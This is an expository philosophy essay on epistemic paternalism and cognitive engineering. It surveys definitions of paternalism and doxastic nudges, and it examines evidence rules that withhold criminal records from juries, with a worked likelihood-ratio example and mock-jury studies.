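# Nonconsultative cognitive engineering: improving people's beliefs without asking them

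## The basic idea and where it comes from

Nonconsultative cognitive engineering is the practice of using a model of how people's minds work to make their beliefs more accurate, without arguing the matter with them or asking their permission. Doctors sometimes do this. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient should have an operation, and knows that people take a risk more calmly when they hear it as a chance of living. The doctor says "The chances of survival are 99 percent" and does not mention a 1 percent chance of dying. The patient comes to believe, correctly, that the operation is the right choice. The doctor has not lied, since the two descriptions of the risk are equivalent, but chose one for its effect on the patient and did not tell the patient so.

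Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, uses this example and introduces the term "paternalistic cognitive engineering" for cases to which the affected person could reasonably object. Kitsik uses "cognitive engineering" to mean deliberately shaping how someone forms beliefs, based on assumptions about how that person's mind works. (The term also names a different subject, a branch of human-factors design.) The engineer is the person or body that does the shaping, and the target is the person whose beliefs change. A court that withholds misleading evidence from a jury can be an engineer, and so can a campaigner who tries to drive a word out of use because it comes with a false stereotype.

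### Some terms

A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Heuristics usually work well enough. A bias is a systematic tendency to err in one direction, and biases often come from using a heuristic where it works poorly. The doctor in the example exploits a framing effect, in which people react differently to the same fact when the wording changes.

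Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, defines paternalism as limiting people's free choices, without their consent, for the sake of their best interests. A spouse who hides the cake from a partner on a new diet is acting paternalistically, and so is a state that makes drivers wear seat belts for their own sake. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, has to stipulate that the law is for the drivers' own sake, because an unbelted passenger can also injure the other people in the car, and a law that protects other people needs no paternalistic defence. *Internal and External Paternalism* gives a broader definition, under which interfering with someone's decision-making is enough. This includes restricting what they can find out, deliberately misinforming them, and manipulating them in general.

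"Epistemic" means having to do with belief and knowledge, so an epistemic good is whatever makes someone better off as a believer. Philosophers disagree about what counts as one. Veritism is the view that, from a purely epistemic standpoint, only having true beliefs and avoiding false ones ultimately matters. Pritchard thinks that even a veritist should consider more than whether beliefs are true when judging paternalism, because knowledge may be worth more than mere true belief for practical or ethical reasons. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, adds understanding and good intellectual habits. Kitsik also counts attending to important matters as an epistemic improvement, even when the person's true beliefs stay the same.

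Finally, a pro tanto reason counts for or against doing something, but other reasons can outweigh it. Having promised to meet a friend is a pro tanto reason to turn up. An accident on the way may outweigh the promise, but the promise is still a reason to go.

### From Goldman to nudges

The worry about managing other people's beliefs for their own good is old. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, the introduction to an essay collection, trace it to Plato's noble lie on one side and John Stuart Mill's defence of open debate on the other. The modern discussion starts with the epistemologist Alvin Goldman's 1991 paper "Epistemic Paternalism: Communication Control in Law and Society". According to Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Goldman coined "epistemic paternalism" for cases where someone who controls a channel of communication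 substitutes their own judgment for the audience's to improve the audience's beliefs.

Goldman's fairly modest thesis was that a person who controls the evidence on a question sometimes need not share all of it, if withholding some makes the audience more likely to reach the truth. His main example was the law of evidence, which keeps certain facts from jurors, but he also had schools, advertising and the news in mind. Health classes do not give "equal time to drug pushers", as Jackson quotes the paper, and regulators stop companies from making deceptive claims about their products. Goldman was arguing partly against the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who had appealed to the value of autonomy in doubting whether anyone should protect people from forming false beliefs. Goldman took this doubt seriously, and Bernal and Axtell report that he made the legitimacy of such control depend on who holds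 it, how far it reaches and what rights citizens have. Croce notes that he also required grounds for considering the controller an expert.

Few epistemologists took up the subject at first. As late as 2013, Pritchard described Goldman's paper as really the only substantive discussion of it in epistemology.

Meanwhile, a related debate had grown much larger. In 2008 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Nudge*. A nudge is, roughly, a subtle change to people's surroundings that influences what they choose without coercing them, often for their own good. Their stock examples are putting the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria and setting a fairly high default rate for retirement saving. Goldman's controllers mostly withheld information, whereas Thaler and Sunstein drew attention to methods that withhold nothing, such as keeping the unhealthy food available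 but one shelf down.

Nudges in this original sense act on choices, and their extension to beliefs draws partly on the work of critics. In 2010 Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch pointed out that some nudges use flaws in human decision-making to get people to pick one option over another. They called this "shaping", in contrast to rational persuasion. Kitsik adopted the notion with two changes. First, the engineer need not exploit a flaw and can use any assumption about how the target thinks, such as that people listen more readily to members of their own political party, whether or not that habit is a defect. Second, Kitsik is concerned with how people form beliefs rather than how they make choices, although she doubts that the distinction is principled, since a good choice can be seen as a true belief about what to do.

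### Ahlstrom-Vij's definition

The first book-length defence of the idea within epistemology was *Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2013). It argues that people are prone to bias and overrate their own reasoning, so they can see why others should take advice or use a reasoning aid but tend not to see why they should do so themselves. Offers of help will therefore often fail with the people who need it. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that it is sometimes justifiable to interfere with someone's inquiry for their own epistemic good without consulting them, since asking first would give the overconfident a chance to decline.

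On Ahlstrom-Vij's account a practice is epistemically paternalistic if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Interference.** The practice interferes with the target's ability to go about an inquiry (to access, collect and evaluate information) in whatever way the target sees fit.
2. **Non-consultation.** Nobody asks the target about the interference, or somebody asks and then does not listen.
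3. **Improvement.** The aim is to make the target epistemically better off, possibly as a means to some further end.

In one of Croce's examples, a health department requires clinicians to use a statistical model when they make a diagnosis, because clinicians tend to overestimate their own diagnostic ability. The department cannot make them believe a correct diagnosis on command, so it interferes with how they reach one, by dictating which information they gather. Some clinicians may be glad of the model, but the policy still meets the second condition, which requires only that the department act regardless of what they think. The third condition requires only that the department aim to improve their diagnoses. If the model makes diagnoses worse, the department may have acted without justification, but it still acted paternalistically. Croce mentions that Gerald Dworkin, a leading writer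 on paternalism in general, would require actual success instead.

The definition is broader than Goldman's, and Jackson's examples show why one might want that. If epistemic paternalism only meant withholding evidence, it would exclude forcing evidence on someone, as when a doctor tells a patient about a condition after the patient has chosen not to know. It would also exclude a philosophy teacher who presents two theories fairly, then dwells on the merits of simplicity and says nothing about explanatory power, so that the class leans towards the simpler theory. And it would exclude changing the order in which people receive the facts, which affects what ordinary reasoners conclude even though it should not matter to ideal ones. The last two cases are similar to the doctor's choice of words about the operation, because the engineer changes how people weigh the evidence they have.

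### Why critics find it too wide

Fabien Medvecky pointed out in 2020 that ordinary conversation seems to meet all three conditions. When someone asks for the time at 2:58, a speaker might answer "three o'clock". The speaker withholds the exact time because the rounded figure suits the hearer better, and does so without asking which the hearer would prefer. People do this whenever they decide what to include or leave out for a particular listener, and anyone who explains science to the public does it routinely.

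In Jackson's counterexample, an author writes a book about the philosophy of mind and a professor assigns it. The students learn a good deal from it, and some change their views radically. The author has affected their inquiry for their epistemic good, and none of them consented to the book being written, but it would be odd to call the author paternalistic.

Medvecky and Jackson draw opposite conclusions from such cases. Medvecky concludes that epistemic paternalism is mostly harmless and often necessary. As Bernal and Axtell summarise the argument, people are usually suspicious of paternalism because they wrongly assume that individuals can and want to find things out without interference from others, when they should be suspicious of testimony that ignores its audience's needs. Jackson thinks the definition is at fault and tries to fix it. One fix is to require that the interference be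 intentional. This excludes the many occasions on which people fail to pass something on without thinking about it, but it does not exclude the book, since the author presumably meant to improve somebody's understanding. The book still counts even though the author had no particular students in mind, just as a government that walls off a dangerous stretch of mountain path acts paternalistically towards hikers it will never meet.

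Consent looks more promising. A student who takes the book from a library shelf has not agreed to its being written but has chosen to read it, and perhaps that choice is the consent that matters. Jackson also observes that interference comes in degrees, from a neighbour talking too much about their job, to a friend handing over a pamphlet, to lying and brainwashing. Jackson's eventual definition is therefore intentionally and significantly interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Jackson calls something close to this promising but admits that it is not yet precise. The definition excludes the neighbour and the pamphlet mainly through the word "significantly", but it doesn't specify how much interference is significant.

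Jackson has a separate reason for preferring consent to consultation. If I ask you whether I may interfere, hear "no" and carry on, I have in a sense consulted you. This is a fair objection to a condition that requires only that the person not be asked, but not to Ahlstrom-Vij's condition as Kitsik states it, under which a person who is asked and then ignored has not been consulted.

Ahlstrom-Vij expected the second condition to explain what is "arrogant" about paternalism, namely its disregard for what people want. The clock and book examples suggest that it cannot do so alone, because helping someone in a small way without asking is usually not arrogant. The matter remains open. Bondy (2024) still considers how best to characterise epistemic paternalism, and whether even rational persuasion can be disrespectful in the way that some paternalism is.

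### Kitsik's narrower category

Kitsik's essay appeared online in July 2022 and in print in December 2023. It mostly steps around the quarrel over the definition. Kitsik keeps "epistemic paternalism" for the broad phenomenon, as a matter of convenience, and then marks off a part of it that has something wrong with it. The reason for doing so is simple enough. If telling someone the time is epistemic paternalism, then showing that a practice is epistemic paternalism is no criticism of it. Paternalistic cognitive engineering has these features:

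1. **Objectionable cognitive engineering.** The engineer deliberately and reflectively shapes the target's belief formation in the light of assumptions about the target's cognitive system, and the target, if not consulted, could reasonably regard this as violating their sovereignty over their own belief formation (their entitlement to govern it themselves).
2. **Non-consultation.** This is the same as in Ahlstrom-Vij's definition.
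3. **Improvement.** This too is the same, except that "epistemic" has the broad sense that includes attention to important matters.

The first condition narrows the category. Most people round off the time without reflecting on it, so they are not engaged in cognitive engineering. Someone might do it deliberately, with the limits of human attention in mind, but a hearer could not reasonably complain that their mind had been violated. A patient could reasonably complain about the doctor who chose the 99 percent wording, because the doctor could have recommended the operation openly and given the reasons. Some serious wrongs also fall outside the category. A doctor who discloses a diagnosis against the patient's stated wish may wrong the patient badly, but the disclosure does not depend on any theory of how the patient thinks. Kitsik accepts this because the category is not meant to include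 every objectionable form of epistemic paternalism. The target's possible complaint is a pro tanto reason against a practice in the category, so the practice may still be permissible.

Each condition leaves questions open. The first requires a way to tell cognitive engineering from ordinary teaching and arguing. The distinction is not obvious, because any competent teacher has some model of the pupils' minds. The first condition also requires a standard for when a complaint is reasonable. Kitsik does not use the target's actual feelings as the standard, because some people feel intruded upon when anyone politely argues against their politics. She also does not claim that there is one correct list of intrusive practices. Some people find the food at eye level disturbingly controlling while others are grateful for it, and both attitudes may be reasonable.

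The difficulty with non-consultation is saying who has to be asked, about what, and what counts as having listened. This is manageable with one patient in a consulting room, but much harder when the target is everyone who speaks a language.

The improvement condition leaves open which changes make a believer better off, and whether a true belief counts as knowledge if someone else steered the person into it. Mixed motives are another difficulty. Jackson observes that a judge who keeps evidence from a jury mainly wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed, and would probably stop caring whether the jurors' beliefs were true if false ones served that purpose better. Requiring purely epistemic motives would leave hardly any real cases, except perhaps the teaching of very abstract subjects, but allowing mixed motives makes it hard to distinguish epistemic paternalism from the ordinary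 kind. Ahlstrom-Vij and Kitsik both allow the epistemic aim to serve a further one, which keeps juries and patients within the subject but makes its border with paternalism in general less clear.

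## How cognitive engineering differs from argument, information and force

The doctor who says "99 percent" is doing cognitive engineering. The doctor hasn't argued for the operation, forced anything on the patient, or given any information that the other wording would have left out. On Kitsik's definition, cognitive engineering must be both deliberate and reflective, meaning that the engineer intends to affect the target's beliefs and has thought about how to do it. Habit isn't enough, even when it draws on a good deal of unconscious knowledge about what listeners can take in.

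The engineer must also rely on assumptions about how the target thinks. This condition narrows the definition more than any other. It excludes the doctor who discloses an unwanted diagnosis, although the disclosure is still epistemic paternalism. The doctor does assume, for example, that the patient understands the language and will believe a doctor, but if such assumptions were enough, all speech would be cognitive engineering.

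Kitsik doesn't say how substantial an assumption has to be. Her examples suggest testing whether the assumption explains why the engineer chose this method over a plainer one. A doctor who had never heard of framing effects would have no reason to prefer "99 percent survive" to "1 percent die". But the doctor who discloses the unwanted diagnosis would use the same words whatever psychologists discovered about patients.

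The definition doesn't require good intentions. An advertiser who studies which claims people remember and words an advertisement accordingly is doing cognitive engineering. Cognitive engineering is paternalistic only if it meets Kitsik's further conditions, one of which is that the engineer aims to make the target better off as a believer.

### Shaping and the use of flaws

Shaping, which Kitsik adapted from Hausman and Welch, is narrower because it requires the use of a flaw. Hausman and Welch distinguish it from ordinary help with a pension example, which Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. An employer who sets up a voluntary retirement plan gives employees a new option, and any extra saving comes mainly from that option. An employer who makes saving the default, knowing that people tend to stick with defaults, leaves the options almost unchanged and pushes employees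 towards one of them. Hausman and Welch think this reduces the employees' autonomy, by which they mean control over their own evaluations and deliberation.

Some measures draw on the same psychology without pushing anyone in a particular direction. Hausman and Welch mention cooling-off periods, which give people time to reconsider, and mandated choice, which makes people pick an option themselves instead of ending up with a default. They think these measures help people choose rationally. Similar measures are possible for beliefs. For example, a judge might send a jury home for the night because tired people weigh evidence badly, without caring which verdict the jurors reach. This would be cognitive engineering, since the judge acts on an assumption about how jurors think, but it would not be shaping.

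Because Kitsik does not require a flaw, we can identify cognitive engineering without first settling whether a mental habit is a defect. This matters because the philosopher Neil Levy argues that nudges usually work by giving people reasons. The patient may hear "99 percent survive" as a doctor's recommendation, which is a good reason to have an operation. If so, the patient has responded sensibly and the doctor has exploited no flaw, so it is doubtful that the doctor has shaped the patient's choice in Hausman and Welch's sense, but it is still cognitive engineering. Kitsik allows that Levy may be right, but replies that the patient could still object to receiving the recommendation in this form when the doctor could have made it openly. She therefore contrasts cognitive engineering with explicit persuading, informing and educating, and accepts that an engineer may also be giving reasons.

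Hausman and Welch raise the difficulty for any such contrast that honest persuasion may succeed because of "the softness of our smile or our aura of authority" and not because of the argument. They reply that the persuader's aim makes a large difference, even if purely rational persuasion is impossible. Kitsik's definition can accommodate this, because it depends on what the engineer has in mind. A lecturer with a naturally reassuring voice is just lecturing, but one who has practised the voice because it makes audiences less critical is also doing some engineering.

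Hausman and Welch see a similarity between these methods and force, since someone who uses force, threats, false information or another person's mental foibles is in each case trying to substitute their own judgment for the other person's. But they do not think that working on the mind is always milder than force. Suppose that subliminal messages worked well, and that the government flashed "Brush your teeth!" on the screen during popular television programmes. Compare this with punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who resents the law but buckles up has still weighed the options and chosen one, although the government has made the other option worse. With the subliminal message, the government interferes with the weighing. Hausman and Welch think that the message may be the greater threat to liberty in a broad sense, even though it punishes nobody.

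### Nudges on choices

The most detailed attempts to describe influences that fall between argument and force are definitions of a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein's definition covers any aspect of how a choice is set up that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. This is so broad that, as Hausman (2022) points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, it could include both slipping Valium into a rich and stingy uncle's dinner before asking for a loan and offering voters a course in decision theory. Hausman now calls all non-coercive influence "steering" and keeps "nudging" for changes to the circumstances in which people choose, such as a new default.

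Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, narrows the definition in another way. On this account, A nudges B when A makes it more likely that B will do something, mainly by triggering B's shallow cognitive processes, while B keeps the same options and could easily do otherwise. Shallow processes are fast, take little effort and involve less than full deliberation. B can easily do otherwise only if B is able to notice the pressure and hold back the response, and nothing in the situation, such as stress, tiredness or deception, makes this much harder.

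Saghai applies the test to a television advertisement for a medicine in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist this, but not easily, so the advertisement is not a nudge. Researchers in one study made participants keener to eat asparagus by planting a false memory of having loved it as a child, and this is not a nudge either. Saghai calls such influences "behavioural prods". A campaign in Montana truthfully told students that 81 percent of them had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. Saghai says this is a nudge, although it is missing from a later tally of nudges, and that it would not be one if the campaigners had inflated the figure.

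This gives a scale of control. Removing an option, physical force and threats are at one end, and Saghai considers all three fully controlling. Prods come next, then nudges. Rational persuasion is at the other end and exercises no control, because the other person can judge the reasons on their merits. Incentives can fall on either side of the line between prods and nudges, depending on how hard they are to turn down.

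### From choices to beliefs

Saghai's definition concerns what people do. Doxastic nudges act on doxastic states, which include belief, disbelief, suspended judgment and degrees of confidence. In *Nudging for Judging that p*, Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025) begin with the simplest adaptation of Saghai's definition, replacing "do something" with "hold some doxastic state". They call this the Doxastic Result View and find it too broad. If a cafeteria nudges you into taking the vegetarian dish by putting it at eye level, you will then believe that you have taken it. The nudge helped to cause this belief, but you formed it in the normal way, by noticing what was on your tray, and it raises no question about your autonomy as a believer.

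The Doxastic Result View also keeps Saghai's conditions about options and easy resistance, which don't suit beliefs. People don't usually choose what to believe from a set of options. Overwhelming evidence may make a belief impossible to resist, but giving someone that evidence is not coercion in any sense that matters. Saghai also says that the test of easy resistance does not apply to someone with no prior preference, goal or belief that bears on the matter, because that person has nothing to set against the influence. The influence therefore isn't a nudge. Applied to belief, this would mean that nobody could nudge a patient who had no view about an operation, although such patients are presumably the easiest to influence.

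Piedrahita and Vermaire next consider the Shallow Processes View, which drops the conditions about options and resistance and instead requires that shallow processes produce the belief directly. This view handles the vegetarian dish case, because the belief about the dish comes from ordinary observation after the nudge has taken effect. But it fails on a case they call Obvious Phone. While talking to a friend, you take the new iPhone out of your pocket and hold it at eye level, and your friend comes to believe that you have it. The process was fast and effortless and involved no deliberation, so the Shallow Processes View counts this as a nudge, even though you have only shown your friend excellent evidence. Seeing is a shallow process in Saghai's sense, and so is much else that people do rationally, so the speed of a process cannot distinguish nudging from informing.

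The definition in Grundmann's *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* seems to avoid this. A nudges B towards a doxastic attitude when A intentionally makes B more likely to have it by triggering B's shallow processes, while preserving "both the represented facts and B's rational control". The definition is limited to nudges that work only on automatic processes, so it leaves out calorie labels, which work by informing people. B keeps rational control if B can still revise the attitude in light of further evidence. This condition separates nudging from indoctrination and brainwashing without assuming that people choose their beliefs. The condition about represented facts seems to separate nudging from giving evidence. Your friend did not know the fact about the phone before you took it out, so showing it changes the represented facts.

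Piedrahita and Vermaire have two cases against the condition about facts:

- **Decoy.** A cinema sells a small popcorn for $4 and a large one for $7. It adds a medium one for $6.50, which makes the large look like better value, and more customers order the large.
- **Celebrity Endorsement.** A politician's team hires a famous and well-liked actor to read the lines in a campaign advertisement, which an unknown volunteer could have read.

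Both are typical nudges, and in both the targets learn something new. The customers now know that there is a medium size, and the viewers know that the actor appears in the advertisement. If nudging must leave the represented facts unchanged, neither case is a nudge, and if it need not, it's unclear why Obvious Phone is not one. Grundmann's main example has the same problem. A politician is guilty of murder, and a court's public relations manager wants his loyal supporters to accept this. The manager succeeds by choosing pictures that make the politician look unpleasant. The supporters learn at least that there are unflattering pictures of him.

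Grundmann says little about what "represented facts" means, so the definition could perhaps be repaired by requiring only the facts relevant to the question to stay the same. The fact that a $6.50 popcorn exists has little bearing on whether the large one is worth $7, and a man's appearance in a photograph has very little bearing on whether he killed someone, whereas seeing your phone bears directly on whether you have one. But a fact is relevant to a question because it gives some reason for one answer or another, so the repaired definition would rely on the idea of a reason, which Piedrahita and Vermaire think a definition needs.

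### The Normative View

Piedrahita and Vermaire call their own definition the Normative View. "Normative" refers to its use of the notion of a reason, and does not mean that nudges are all good or all bad. On this view, A doxastically nudges B into some doxastic state if and only if:

1. A makes B more likely to have the state by intervening in B's circumstances.
2. A preserves B's rational control over the state.
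3. The rational force of the intervention does not explain its effect.

Rational control again excludes brainwashing, along with hypnosis and giving someone a belief through electrical pulses to the brain. The new condition, about rational force, excludes Obvious Phone, because seeing the phone amply justifies your friend's belief and explains why your friend has it. It includes Decoy, because the new size does more to sell the large popcorn than to show that it is good value.

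In Celebrity Endorsement, the actor's appearance does give viewers a weak reason to believe the advertisement. An actor whom people respect might well be trustworthy, and a trustworthy person would be less willing to read out falsehoods. But the campaign team hopes that the actor's voice and the memory of many kindly characters will account for most of the effect. They would not expect the same result from a notice telling voters that the actor had agreed to take part. Weak reasons are also very easy to find. For example, the iron in a car is a reason to eat it. Piedrahita and Vermaire therefore count an influence as a nudge if its effect on belief is out of proportion to the reasons it gives, even if it gives some.

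The definitions also differ on how much freedom a nudge must leave people. Saghai requires that people can easily resist it at the time, while Grundmann, Piedrahita and Vermaire require only that evidence can still change people's minds. Viewers of the medicine advertisement may find it hard to attend to the side effects while watching butterflies, but they could still change their minds about the medicine after reading the leaflet in the packet. The advertisement is not a nudge on Saghai's definition, but it seems to be one on the Normative View. So a doxastic nudge can be fairly manipulative, and it would be a mistake to assume that it leaves people in control, as a nudge in Saghai's sense does.

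Lies and bad arguments are harder to classify. Saghai would not count a convincing lie from a trusted source as a nudge, because people who expect the truth cannot easily resist it. The Normative View seems to exclude it too, but because people are usually right to believe a trusted source, so the apparent evidence explains the effect. A fallacious argument that convinces people seems to be a nudge on the Normative View, because it has little rational force. Piedrahita and Vermaire might accept this, since they mention the ancient charge that Socrates made the weaker argument the stronger as an early sign of concern about non-rational influence. But the Normative View then separates nudging from good argument, not from argument in general.

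Parmer (2022) raises a different objection in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*. Parmer thinks that a definition of nudging should not settle whether people who respond to nudges are reasoning badly, because that is one of the main questions in the ethics of nudging. Parmer instead defines nudging through people's dispositions to decide by particular heuristics, which leaves open whether deciding that way is sensible. For example, someone in a cafeteria may be disposed to take the first dish that is good enough, and a nudge is a feature of the cafeteria that lets this disposition operate.

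Parmer's objection was aimed at earlier definitions, on which nudges work through biases or non-rational mechanisms. Piedrahita and Vermaire avoid part of it because they do not classify any mental process as rational or irrational in itself. A process that serves people well when they look at a phone may mislead them when they look at an unflattering photograph. But the objection still has some force against their view, because identifying a nudge requires knowing how strong a reason it gives and how strongly people respond to it, and both can be hard to establish. If people always responded in proportion to the reasons, hardly anything would be a nudge. Piedrahita and Vermaire accept this, since they think the concept would then be of little interest anyway.

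Of the definitions here, the Normative View fits the cases best, and it identifies the feature that makes people uneasy about nudges. It is less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its leaflet is a nudge. In their blog post *Nudging for Better Beliefs*, Piedrahita and Vermaire concede that it can be hard to tell a nudge from evidence or an argument, and that no definition has won wide acceptance.

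### Where nudging and cognitive engineering come apart

Many of the standard cases, including the doctor's wording (on most accounts) and the campaign's choice of actor, are both doxastic nudges and cognitive engineering. But whether something is cognitive engineering depends on what the engineer has thought about and intends. On the Normative View, whether something is a doxastic nudge depends on how it affects the target, so people can nudge each other without meaning to. For example, a newspaper editor who is short of time might use the first photograph of a defendant they find, and it might happen to make readers think the defendant is guilty. The editor has nudged the readers, but this isn't cognitive engineering because the editor didn't intend to influence their beliefs. Saghai and Grundmann consider only intentional nudges, which brings nudging closer to cognitive engineering.

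Neither nudging nor cognitive engineering requires good intentions. Businesses nudge their customers for profit, and this counts as cognitive engineering when they use a theory of how customers think.

Some cognitive engineering, however, is probably not nudging. A judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury assumes that jurors would give those crimes too much weight. Grundmann distinguishes this from nudging because the jurors still deliberate rationally about the evidence they hear. It is less clear whether this is nudging on the Normative View. Piedrahita and Vermaire think that one way to nudge people is to remove distractions that would stop them from responding to good evidence, and a record of past crimes could be such a distraction.

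Brainwashing, a clearer case, is not a nudge on anyone's definition, but Kitsik's definition of cognitive engineering does not require that the target remain able to revise the belief. Taken literally, her definition includes an interrogator who uses a theory of the mind to break down a prisoner's beliefs. It does not include force that only limits what people can do, such as locking a library to keep them from reading. Kitsik does not discuss brainwashing, and she is concerned with gentler methods.

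Teaching is harder for the definition to exclude. A course that explains common biases to jurors is deliberate and based on a model of how jurors think, so it fits the definition as worded. Yet Kitsik treats educating people about their biases as an alternative to cognitive engineering. The definition therefore has to exclude openly telling people things and letting them judge for themselves, even if the preparation drew heavily on psychology.

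Piedrahita and Vermaire suggest that doxastic nudges raise a different worry from nudges that act directly on behaviour. A default can steer someone into an organ donation scheme without the person ever forming a belief about it. The worry in that case is that other people are controlling the person like a puppet, which is close to coercion. Someone who acts on a nudged belief still decides what to do, but uses information that another person has arranged. Piedrahita and Vermaire compare this threat to deception.

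The table below sorts eight examples. An influence "relies on a model of the mind" if its method was chosen because of an assumption about how the target thinks, and it "works by force of reasons" if it gives reasons strong enough to explain its effect.

| Example | Deliberate? | Relies on a model of the mind? | Works by force of reasons? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You show a friend your new phone so that the friend will know you have it | Yes | No | Yes | Giving evidence |
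| A doctor tells a patient an unwanted diagnosis for the patient's own good | Yes | No | Yes | Epistemic paternalism without cognitive engineering |
| A doctor says "99 percent survive" because of the framing effect | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Cognitive engineering, and a nudge unless Levy is right about the reasons |
| A campaign hires a well-liked actor to read its advertisement | Yes | Yes | Only slightly | Cognitive engineering and a nudge, but not paternalistic if the aim is just to win |
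| A hurried editor happens to print an unflattering photograph of a defendant | No | No | No | A nudge on the Normative View, but not cognitive engineering |
| A judge keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury | Yes | Yes | Mostly, through the evidence that remains | Cognitive engineering, but not a nudge for Grundmann |
| An interrogator brainwashes a prisoner with the help of psychology | Yes | Yes | No | Not a nudge, but cognitive engineering if one takes the definition literally |
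| A court teaches jurors about common biases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open education, which Kitsik contrasts with cognitive engineering |

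## Choosing which evidence people see

A judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from a jury is trying to bring the jurors closer to the truth by giving them less evidence. Dufraimont (2008) calls the common law of evidence "counterintuitive" because truth seems most likely to emerge when people reason freely from all the available information. The orthodox explanation for withholding evidence is that jurors are untrained and can't evaluate it competently without help.

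### Goldman's argument

Most epistemologists accept that a person should base a belief on all the evidence they have, and should collect more when they can easily do so. Goldman asked whether a similar rule holds between people. If X is making up their mind on some question and Y controls the evidence, the rule would require Y, from a purely epistemic point of view, to give X all the relevant evidence that Y can easily supply. Goldman argues against the rule on the grounds that courts routinely withhold such evidence, apparently with good reason.

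His main examples come from the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, of confusing the issues or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Rule 404 forbids lawyers to use evidence of a person's character or other crimes to argue that the person acted in character this time. A prosecutor may still bring up an earlier burglary for another purpose, such as showing that the defendant knew how to disable a particular alarm.

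These rules assume that jurors respond to a criminal record in the right direction but too strongly. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that courts exclude evidence of bad character because "it is said to weigh too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant.

The legal scholar Richard Lempert, whose reconstruction of the relevance rules Goldman used, pointed out that a defendant's criminal record can do harm in another way. Jurors who learn that he has hurt people before may care less about convicting him wrongly, and so convict on weaker evidence, even though their beliefs about his guilt could be accurate. Keeping the record from them would then improve their verdict without improving their beliefs, which hardly seems to count as epistemic paternalism.

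Courts exclude some evidence for reasons unrelated to how jurors think. For example, they exclude illegally seized evidence largely to discourage illegal searches. The rule about past crimes also has a side benefit for policing, because if records were freely admissible, the police would have more reason to charge someone with a record and stop investigating.

### How much overweighting it takes

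Jurors who give a piece of evidence too much weight are not always better off without it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the other evidence in a trial makes the odds of guilt 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. The defendant also has a previous conviction. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable such a conviction is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the odds that take the conviction into account. Suppose the correct ratio is 1.5 but jurors treat it as 6.

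| What happens to the conviction | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors hear it and weigh it correctly | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Jurors hear it and overweight it | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| The judge withholds it | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The jurors' estimates are more accurate when the conviction is withheld, because they are then 7 percentage points too low, compared with 13 points too high when the jurors are told about it.

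For the general condition, let r be the correct ratio and j the ratio that jurors use, and suppose that r is greater than 1 and j is greater than r. It is easiest to measure error in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a ratio then becomes adding its logarithm. If the judge withholds the conviction, the jurors' log-odds are too low by log r. If the judge admits it, they are too high by log j − log r. Withholding is therefore better when

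log j − log r > log r, that is, when j > r².

In the example r² is 2.25, and the jurors' 6 is well above it. If they had used a ratio of 2, they would have ended up at 86 percent, which is too high but still closer to 82 percent than 75 percent is, and the judge should have let them hear about the conviction. (Withholding would also help if jurors got the direction wrong and took the conviction as a sign of innocence.)

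The condition quickly gets harder to meet as the evidence gets stronger. If the correct ratio is 3, withholding the evidence helps only if jurors would use a ratio above 9, and if the correct ratio is 10, they would have to use one above 100. So the argument works best for weak evidence that people find very impressive. Rule 403 is roughly similar, since judges applying it compare the danger of a piece of evidence with its value as proof.

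If error is measured in percentage points, the threshold in the example is a ratio of 2.6, not 2.25. One might also care only about the verdict. Suppose jurors convict when they are at least 90 percent sure, although the law gives no such number. In the example, jurors would acquit if they weighed the conviction correctly or never heard about it, but convict if they overweighted it, so withholding it produces the right verdict. But suppose the other evidence had made the odds 7 to 1, or 88 percent. Weighing the conviction correctly would bring the jurors to 91 percent, so they should convict, but they acquit if it is withheld. If they hear about it and overweight it, they become 98 percent sure, which is too sure, but they still reach the verdict that the evidence supports.

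### Do jurors overweight criminal records?

Judges could let jurors hear doubtful evidence and then tell them to ignore it, or to use it only for a limited purpose. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants. In a typical study, some mock jurors read about a trial that included inadmissible evidence, and others read about the same trial without it. The evidence still affected verdicts after the judge told jurors to disregard it, though less if the judge gave a reason.

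Whether jurors disregard excluded evidence seems to depend a good deal on why it was excluded. In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997), a judge excluded a wiretap recording either because the police had obtained it illegally or because it was hard to make out. Mock jurors largely ignored the recording when it was excluded as hard to make out, but not when it was excluded as illegally obtained. They seem to have been able to disregard evidence, but unwilling to do so when they thought it was good. This is a problem for the law's authority over jurors, but it isn't clearly a flaw in how they form beliefs.

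Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, gave adults a summary of a trial for car theft or murder and varied the defendant's criminal record. With no record, 42.5 percent voted to convict. The figure was 52.5 percent if the defendant had a conviction for a different sort of crime, 60 percent if it was for perjury and 75 percent if it was for the same crime. The judge's instructions allowed them to use the record only to decide whether to believe the defendant's testimony. But the record made no difference to how credible they found the defendant, and they apparently used it as evidence of guilt.

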